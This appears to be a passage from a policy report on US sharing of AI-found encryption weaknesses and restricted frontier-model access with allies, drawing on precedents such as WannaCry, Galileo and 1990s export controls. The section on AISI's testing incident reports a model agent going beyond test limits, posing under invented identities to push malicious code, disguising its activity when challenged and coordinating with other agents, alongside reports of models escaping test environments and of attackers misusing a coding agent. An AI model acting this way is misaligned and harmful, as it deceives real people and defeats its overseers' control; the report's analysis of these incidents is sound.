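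ANSSI followed on 4 December with a notice saying that, as far as it knew, recently published results had no immediate practical consequences. That was a useful judgement on Anthropic's papers, but a French company that had read the American warning wanted to know about the unpublished discovery.

Canada's notice came on 5 December, three days after the American one. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Advances in artificial intelligence reinforce the need to prepare* (2026) refers in its full title to "future cryptographic threats", whereas the NSA and NCSC referred to algorithms in use now. It is unclear whether Canada, Australia and New Zealand received the briefing that Britain did, or whether Japan received one.

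| Government | Date | Public position | Target for the most important systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 December | Companies disclosed discoveries; no "immediate and widespread" threat | 2030 to 2031 |
| United Kingdom | 3 December | Discovery is new and valid; learned of it through classified channels | End of 2030 |
| Germany | 3 December | No immediate large-scale threat; reviewing the claims | Under review |
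| European Commission | 3 December | Shares the NSA's concerns | 2030 |
| France | 4 December | Published results have no immediate practical effect | End of 2030 |
| Canada | 5 December | Prepare for future threats | 2031 |

The American dates come from an executive order of June 2026, and the Canadian date comes from *Fears over AI’s threat to encryption spark a race* (Balakrishnan, McIntyre and Reevely, 2026). All the targets in the table predate the warning. The NCSC, which knew about the discovery, kept its timetable. German officials did not rule out shortening theirs, according to *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026).

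This could somewhat reassure a German official, because if an ally that has seen the finding thinks 2030 is soon enough, it probably is. But the NCSC might also have kept its old date because Russia or China would learn from a sudden change how serious the finding was.

### Following the advice without the reasons

The case for a warning without the classified details is strongest when the right response doesn't depend on those details. In *NSA drängt zum Umstieg auf Post-Quanten-Krypto*, Cornelißen (2026) advises technical teams to find out where they use cryptography, switch their web servers and remote connections to newer methods, prepare new certificates, and isolate whatever they cannot upgrade. Experts disagree about which algorithms the NSA had in mind, but Cornelißen argues that the answer would change only the order and pace of this work.

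Much of the work involves hybrid encryption, which combines an old method with a post-quantum one. An attacker has to break both to read the message, so a hospital that installs a hybrid is safer even if it doesn't know which method is weak. The BSI's *Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) recommended hybrids in November, before the warning, and ANSSI has recommended them for years.

Most people will only have to install updates to get post-quantum encryption. Whitehouse estimated that it already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that users of reputable services and devices would get the remaining protection automatically. The companies that provide these services and devices also make the browsers and phones that Kenyans use. A government would still have to upgrade the systems that only it maintains, such as a national identity card or the links between its embassies.

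Publishing the details could also do unusual harm, because replacing a cryptographic method takes years. An attacker who learned of a weakness now might be able to use it until 2030 or later. A browser's maker, by comparison, can often repair a flaw within weeks, after which knowing about it is much less useful. Even if a warning named only the algorithm, a hostile state's mathematicians would know where to look.

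The NSA may have revealed some of this anyway. Its list of methods for operators to find and remove included most elliptic curves but not RSA. From this, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda concluded that common 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", probably through an attack that runs on ordinary computers. Adam Back, who runs the bitcoin company Blockstream, called this kind of inference "a reading comprehension mistake", because the NSA's rules had already excluded those curves in 2016.

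Back's explanation of the list is convincing. Matishak and Martin also point out that none of the listed methods had been approved for the most sensitive American networks. Cornelißen objects that this does not explain why the NSA now accepts some hybrids that use one of the suspect curves, or why eight large companies supported the warning. The companies' support shows that they took the discovery seriously, but it does not identify the algorithm.

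### Decisions that need the reasons

Which algorithm is affected does matter for equipment that cannot yet run post-quantum methods. Suppose a German ministry has a satellite link that uses a 256-bit elliptic curve and cannot run post-quantum methods until 2031. In its guidance, the NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. If Valsorda is right, switching the link to RSA would protect it in the meantime. But Prince told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was vulnerable. If he meant that literally, the ministry would spend money on the switch and gain little. Someone who had read the finding could tell the ministry whether the switch would help.

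Hybrids leave a similar problem. If the secret attack has broken the old half of a hybrid, all its security depends on the new half, which is usually based on lattices. Anthropic said its published results "lower our long-term confidence" in the structured lattices that the main American standards use. ANSSI advises adopting standards based on several different mathematical problems, and Anthropic's other papers strengthened the case for lattices without that structure. A government could take its time choosing the new half if it knew the old half was sound, but would want to choose carefully and soon if it knew the old half was broken.

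A government that cannot judge the severity of a threat may also overreact. On 3 December bitcoin fell to its lowest price in two years, which may have been reasonable, since cryptocurrencies depend on some of the methods on the NSA's list. Shares in quantum computing companies rose, which looks more like guesswork, because no agency had announced progress in building a quantum computer. A finance ministry deciding whether to reassure savers had little more information than the investors did.

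Delay may be the more common mistake. Whitehouse complained that some organisations treat the migration deadlines as optional because quantum computers capable of breaking encryption "may never turn up". He said the discovery should end that argument. It certainly would if the attack worked on an ordinary computer, but he could not tell them whether it did. The reluctant manager of a water company therefore heard that she should stop waiting for a quantum computer, but not whether the new attack needs one.

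Allies also have reason to distrust the NSA's public warnings and wonder what they leave out, because the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reports that European officials and researchers fear having to accept American intelligence agencies as the final judges of their digital security. If the NSA did ask the companies to leave this research to it, that fear will grow. The distrust also has causes outside technology. *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust* (Scott, 2026) calls the White House's attempt to annex Greenland early in 2026 a turning point for European officials.

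In this case, though, a suspicious government could follow most of the advice safely. Better encryption makes Germany harder for everyone to spy on, including the NSA, so the agency had little to gain by inventing the danger. A government might still distrust the NSA's recommended replacement. A properly built hybrid of the old and new methods limits that risk, because the old method stays in place even if the new one is worthless.

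### The Five Eyes warning in June

In a three-page statement on 22 June, the cybersecurity agencies of the five allied countries warned that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) called the statement light on details. The agencies asked organisations to patch software quickly, keep systems off the internet unless they needed to be there, and use AI to find weaknesses and respond to incidents sooner.

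The agencies offered little evidence, but in June outsiders could compare the prediction with test results for Mythos Preview that AISI had published two months earlier. Nobody outside the classified channel could check the December warning in this way.

Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) quotes the agencies' warning that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". The prediction has held up well. By November an open-weight Chinese model had matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, and the NCSC had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. An organisation that acted on the warning in June would have been better prepared in the autumn.

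But the advice was so general that it would have been sound even without any new models. A hospital manager who had already heard it many times could not tell from it what to do differently that week. The December warning at least gave her a specific task, replacing old encryption, and a reason to start sooner.

Neither warning would help with a finding like the one imagined earlier, in which a model can get through a brand of firewall common in hospitals, because the hospitals would need to know the brand. Telling every hospital to patch promptly achieves nothing if no patch exists, and telling them all to replace their firewalls would waste a great deal of money. The December case suited public warnings because the replacement already existed, governments had planned the switch, and almost everyone needed to make it anyway.

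### Why findings stay within one government

Some secrecy protects people, but officials also restrict information out of habit. For *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (2025), Daniel Byman interviewed more than 35 current and former American and allied officials and experts, drawing his examples mainly from Australia, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the UK. The most familiar complaint in the paper concerns NOFORN, a marking that bars release to any foreign national. American officials often apply it by default, even to information that would not expose a sensitive source or method.

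Incentives explain much of this. An officer who wrongly releases a document may face harsh penalties, so her safest choice is to share nothing. Agencies also apply different standards and have too few staff to review documents for release. Some allies have their own weaknesses, such as poor technical systems. As a result, sharing can be slow. Two former officials quoted by Byman called the prospect of allies getting intelligence simultaneously and when they need it "remote".

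Larger groups tend to exchange vaguer information, often broad reports without the details, because members fear that the least secure partner will leak it. In Byman's account, the Five Eyes are the main exception, having worked together for decades, but their June statement was for the public and was just as broad.

Trust is also a recurring concern in the interviews. Some allies fear that the United States will use intelligence to steer their decisions. One former official told Byman that sharing raw intelligence helps because agencies can then "check each other's homework". The BSI probably had only the public statements in December, and if so, it could not do this kind of checking.

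Byman asked mostly about problems, and the vast majority of those he interviewed still valued American sharing. He published in January 2025, before the disputes over AI models. AI findings differ from most of the intelligence he discusses because they often come from a company's research rather than from a spy. Newspapers have already named the companies behind the encryption discoveries, so little about the source is left to protect, but the content is still dangerous. Byman's advice to use NOFORN less would apply more easily to an assessment of how serious the weakness is than to the attack itself.

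### Between a press release and the full finding

One compromise is to let a few people from allied governments see the classified findings. The Five Eyes countries exchange liaison officers, who work inside one another's agencies, and run some facilities jointly. Byman credits these exchanges with building personal trust and helping staff get around bureaucratic obstacles.

The BSI could similarly send a cleared cryptographer to work with the NSA. She would read the finding there, but because of the usual rule on onward sharing she would need permission to tell even her own director about it. The two agencies could agree in advance on which questions she may answer:

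- Is the discovery real, and has she checked it herself?
- Does an attack need a quantum computer?
- Which systems should Germany replace first?
- Should Germany bring its deadline forward?

Whitehouse answered part of the first question in public and declined to answer the second. A German minister would probably find such answers more convincing from her own expert than from an American press release. But that expert would see only what the NSA chose to share, and a country without cryptographers would have no expert to send.

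The NSA could also write the finding up in several versions. Byman reports that the United States had recently organised a group to make it easier to release information classified as Secret, a level below Top Secret, to 14 countries (the Five Eyes, Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain). A Secret version of the encryption finding could name the affected algorithms and estimate the resources an attack would need, while leaving out the mathematics. German and French agencies could then rank their systems properly. Poland and South Korea, both American allies, are outside the group. Byman recommends extending high-level sharing beyond the Five Eyes on a limited set of issues, above all to Poland, South Korea, Japan and Germany.

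Another option is outside review, as with Anthropic's lattice papers. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, saw the papers about two weeks before publication and released its own assessment alongside them. ANSSI largely agreed with the panel's technical conclusions. Governments could clear a similar panel, with members from several countries, to study a secret finding and publish only a judgement of its severity. The members might have to accept limits on their later research, and some good candidates would refuse. But the BSI would no longer have to rely on the NSA's word alone.

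None of these arrangements should depend on the finding staying secret until 2030. The NSA wrote of discoveries by "companies", in the plural. If more than one developer's models found something, a foreign developer's model may find it too. As that becomes more likely, the case for withholding the algorithm's name weakens, because secrecy would then mostly keep the information from defenders.

Kenya is not in the group of 14 and would probably have no one on the panel, so it would still depend on the public version. The NSA could make that version more useful at little risk by saying which kinds of system to replace first and how confident it is in the stopgaps. A Kenyan official who can afford to upgrade only the tax authority's connections or its software signatures this year could then use that advice to choose.

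## Whether sharing access causes leaks and whether refusing it weakens allied defence

American officials worry that each new user of a restricted model gives an adversary another way to reach it. Allied governments worry that their banks and hospitals will be easier to attack if they can't use these models. Both fears are reasonable, but the publicly known leaks did not come through allied governments, and nobody has publicly traced a successful attack to a refusal of access.

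### The unauthorised users of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and the companies that could use it, a handful of people in a private online forum began using it without authorisation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported this two weeks later, citing documents and a person familiar with the matter. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

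The group got in through a contractor's systems. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how its members reportedly guessed where the model was on the internet. Anthropic opened an investigation and said it had found no sign that the breach had affected its core systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* presents the breach as a warning against relying on contractors' systems, rather than technical controls, to keep people out.

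As far as is known, the group could only send the model questions and did not get its weights, so Anthropic could cut off its access. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for hacking. But its members used Mythos regularly for two weeks before the story appeared, and they demonstrated it to a journalist, which a foreign intelligence service would not have done.

At the end of April, the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to 120, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. It was concerned about misuse, and also that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve more users without slowing the model down for federal agencies, including the NSA. The concern about computing power would apply even to a perfectly secure ally. OpenAI, meanwhile,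 was offering thousands of vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, which was less capable than Mythos at finding flaws.

An adversary may not need a leak, because attackers have repeatedly got past the safeguards on models that anyone can buy. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, which it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the group used Anthropic's commercial coding agent for an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. A small number of the break-ins succeeded. The agent invented some results, so people had to check its work. Keeping AISI away from new models would not have prevented the campaign, because the group used a product already on sale.

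### AISI's testing incident

No leak of a model through AISI, ENISA or any other foreign government tester has become public. That is some reassurance, though a government might hide a leak, and ENISA had been testing restricted models for only three months by December. AISI did have a serious accident when models it was testing acted against people outside the test.

In late July, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

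Most of the 19 actions were part of the attempted supply-chain attack, in which a Mythos 5 agent used invented identities to promote a malicious change to an open-source project. The agent first researched the project's maintainers. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used its accounts.

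AISI's instructions were partly to blame. In some runs, an error in them made the task appear impossible within the rules. But agents also went outside the task in runs where the instructions were correct. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert. A maintainer had already refused the malicious change, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code had opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that it was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

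Nobody outside AISI gained access to Mythos 5 through this incident. Some attack code did reach the public internet. OpenAI says its model set up a server to host such code, though the setup did not work. The incident is therefore evidence of poor containment, not of a foreign government passing on secrets or failing to protect an account.

American companies had similar accidents that summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment the company believed was isolated and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to Reuters, Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and blamed them on a third party's misconfigured test environment. Meta admitted in August that its AI had hacked another company.

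| Incident in 2026 | Where the failure occurred | What got out |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, April | A contractor's systems | Use of the model |
| OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, July | The developer's own test environment | Attacks by the models |
| Anthropic's three test incidents, disclosed in July | A third party's test environment | Unintended access to the internet and other systems |
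| AISI's incident, July | A foreign government's test environment | Attempts to deceive real people, and some attack code |

The only case in the table in which outsiders gained use of a restricted model arose at a contractor, which shows that limiting a model to American companies does not keep it contained. Contractors get much less attention than allied governments in the debate over access. The table can't show that foreign governments are safer than companies, because companies and their contractors run far more tests and so have more chances to fail.

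AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing that week. With help from the NCSC, it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reviewed how it designed them. Anthropic had also paused outside cyber testing of its unreleased models, but only for several weeks.

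AISI may have lost less than it seemed when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, because the pause would have kept it from running its riskiest tests on the model that month. There is no public evidence that the incident caused the refusal or the White House request that followed. Kelly notes that the official who defended the request cited the companies' nationality and existing policy.

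If leaks are the concern, the United States could make access conditional on good security instead of refusing it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on consultations with 39 experts and proposes common rules to protect models from theft and manipulation while outsiders test them. Google, which would have to follow such rules, supported the project. Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, gives practical steps, such as issuing short-lived credentials and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns testers not to rely only on instructions to the model, which would not have been enough at AISI.

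### Who falls behind without the newest models

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, explain why AI could expose many organisations that have so far escaped attack. These "trailing-edge organizations" run old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. A British government survey found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication.

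Many potential targets are safe today only because skilled attackers are scarce and choose more profitable ones. Murphy and Stone expect AI to change this by doing much of the attackers' work, letting less skilled people launch attacks, and removing clues that investigators use to identify culprits. Attacking a small hospital, which would not have justified a week of a criminal's work, might then become worthwhile if a model could do it in an hour.

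AI also leaves less time to install a patch. A published fix gives attackers hints about the flaw it repairs, and a model can help them work out the rest. One of the two authors exploited several serious published flaws within hours with help from Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model. Many organisations take months to install the patches.

This is a strong argument for patching faster, but a weaker one for giving allies frontier models. Murphy and Stone wrote eight months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and many of the organisations they describe already neglect defences they could buy. Their main example is Equifax, an American credit agency that lost records on about 148 million people in 2017. A better model for finding unknown flaws would not have helped, because the flaw was already public. A fix existed and the US government had warned the company, but its staff missed one application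 on an old system.

When the United States refuses access, well-run organisations abroad probably lose most directly. Murphy and Stone cite earlier research on how the contest between attack and defence changes as both sides spend more. A defender who searches only a little of a program will probably miss the flaw that an attacker finds. But any fixed program has a limited number of flaws, so a defender who searches thoroughly enough can find nearly all of them. A large German bank has the staff to run Mythos over all its software and repair the flaws it finds. Without Mythos, the bank must use an older model.

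Weaker organisations then suffer indirectly. A village clinic in Germany won't search its records software for flaws, but the company that sells it might. If that company cannot use the best tools, the clinic may never receive a patch for a flaw that an attacker later finds.

The loss is much smaller when everyone uses the same software. If Microsoft uses Mythos to find a flaw in Windows and then fixes it, users in Nairobi get the fix too, as long as somebody installs the update. Some fixes still arrive late. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, which many websites and devices use to encrypt connections. Website operators could fix it quickly, but users of industrial equipment containing the same code had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its product, and they never got a fix if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

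Woodward and Rogoyski point out that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as default passwords and unpatched systems. They suggest the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. A ministry with a year's backlog of repairs would gain little from a longer list of flaws. They wrote in August that AI did not yet create a way into systems with sound basic security. That has looked less certain since November, when two OpenAI models solved AISI's Zero Energy range, though the range had no human defenders.

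### Late knowledge and the WannaCry attack

There is still no public proof that a bank, agency or infrastructure operator suffered a break-in because it lacked a restricted model. In June, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days, without warning or any contractual remedy. This did them real harm, but it was less serious than losing patient records.

Such harm would be hard to prove, because a ministry that has suffered a break-in can't easily tell whether Mythos would have found the flaw in time. It may also be too early to expect many victims, since attackers could not download a comparable model until November.

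The nearest precedent is the WannaCry attack of 2017, which American investigators attributed to North Korea. It encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers, caused more than $4 billion in losses and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. The attackers used a flaw in Windows that the NSA had known about for years. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw only after a group of hackers had obtained and leaked the agency's method for exploiting it.

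In that case, the secret leaked from the American agency, not from an ally it had shared the secret with. The NSA's silence also delayed Microsoft's fix, which left British hospitals exposed to a danger that an allied government knew about. But Microsoft released a patch about two months before the attack, and any hospital that installed it was safe. Earlier disclosure would have given hospitals much longer to update their computers, though some would surely still have been late.

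WannaCry is a better argument for telling software makers about flaws than for giving British officials the NSA's tools, because the hospitals did not need to know how the attack worked. But when only a British agency maintains a piece of software, that agency has to fix the flaw, as Microsoft did in 2017, so it needs either to be told about the flaw or to have the means to look for it.

### Why Europe built Galileo

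In the longer term, refusal may lead allies to build a substitute, as they did with satellite navigation. The US military runs GPS, and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than its own. European governments feared that the United States might degrade the signal or cut it off in a crisis. In 2002 they approved the development of Galileo, a European system under civilian control, despite American objections. Galileo began offering services in 2016.

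The United States had stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal almost two years before Europe approved Galileo. This did not reassure Europe, because a later president could have reversed the decision. Lifting the June order and the September request about AISI may reassure allies just as little. They also have more reason to worry than Europe did, because the United States had never cut off GPS to Europe as a whole, but in June it made Anthropic cut off Fable 5.

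But a substitute for a frontier model would be harder to build than Galileo suggests. Ships can still use a navigation system that arrives fourteen years after its approval, and each satellite stays useful for many years, whereas AI models go out of date within months. A European copy of Mythos Preview ready in 2030 would be about as capable as a model anyone could download in 2026.

Europe also kept cooperating with the United States while it built Galileo, its satellite navigation system. The two sides agreed in 2004 to make Galileo and GPS compatible, and ordinary phones now use both. A European AI testing programme could similarly work alongside American ones.

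European ownership did not guarantee access for every ally either. Britain helped to pay for Galileo, then lost access to the system's encrypted government service when it left the EU. It considered building its own satellites but abandoned the plan in 2020. Britain might want to settle its access rights in writing before helping to pay for a European frontier model.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

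For much of the 1990s, US export law treated strong encryption as a weapon. American companies could generally sell mass-market software abroad only if its encryption keys were 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French student used spare computers to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about eight days. Software sold inside the United States could use 128-bit keys, which have 2^88 times as many possible values.

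US export controls on encryption probably helped American intelligence for some years, because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. But the mathematics was public, so foreign companies could write strong encryption themselves. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies complained that they were losing sales, and in January 2000 the government lifted most of the restrictions.

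The export rules were meant to weaken foreigners' encryption, but they still left Americans less secure fifteen years after the government gave them up. Many programs kept the weak export mode so that they could still communicate with older software. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could force some modern browsers and websites, including the NSA's own website, to use it.

Controls on AI models are similarly meant to protect an American security interest by limiting what foreign defenders can use. Fable 5.1 resembles an export version because its safeguards interfere with some of the hacking tasks defenders use to test their systems. The security case for controlling models is stronger than the case for controlling encryption, though, because encryption mostly protects its users, while a model such as Mythos can also be used to attack other people.

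A frontier model is also harder for foreigners to replace than encryption software was. A good programmer could write an encryption program from a textbook, but nobody outside the United States and China has built a model equal to Mythos 5. A control on models could therefore hold back most countries for longer than the encryption controls did. But one willing foreign supplier is enough to undermine it, and Chinese companies have been publishing open-weight models only several months behind the best American ones.

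### Whether China gains

The Peterson Institute for International Economics, a think tank in Washington, argues that ad hoc controls on AI models could help China. A German company building a model into a machine it will sell for ten years, for instance, may care more about keeping the model than about having the newest one. After June, it could not be sure of keeping an American model that ran on the developer's servers, but it can keep a Chinese open-weight model it has already downloaded, whatever either government does.

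A published rule would drive away fewer of these customers, because they could judge in advance whether it was likely to affect them. The argument is therefore much stronger against an ad hoc measure, such as an unexpected letter that covers every foreigner, than against a narrow control with known conditions.

It is too early to say how many customers have switched because of the June order. Chinese models were already popular, partly because companies can run and adapt them without paying for each answer. Companies can also switch AI models, and switch back, far more easily than Europe could replace GPS, so one short interruption may do little lasting harm. Repeated interruptions would give customers a reason to stay away. China may also lose its advantage if it restricts exports of its own best models.

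The comparison with lost customers works less well for government testers, because AISI does not want a product and cannot learn what Mythos 5.1 would do by testing a Chinese model. Refusing AISI access sends little business to China, but it leaves the United States with one fewer experienced team looking for faults in American models. In July, AISI saw Mythos 5 try to manipulate real people, which it had never observed a model do before. Anthropic then did its own analysis of the behaviour, as AISI (2026) reports in its October inquiry.
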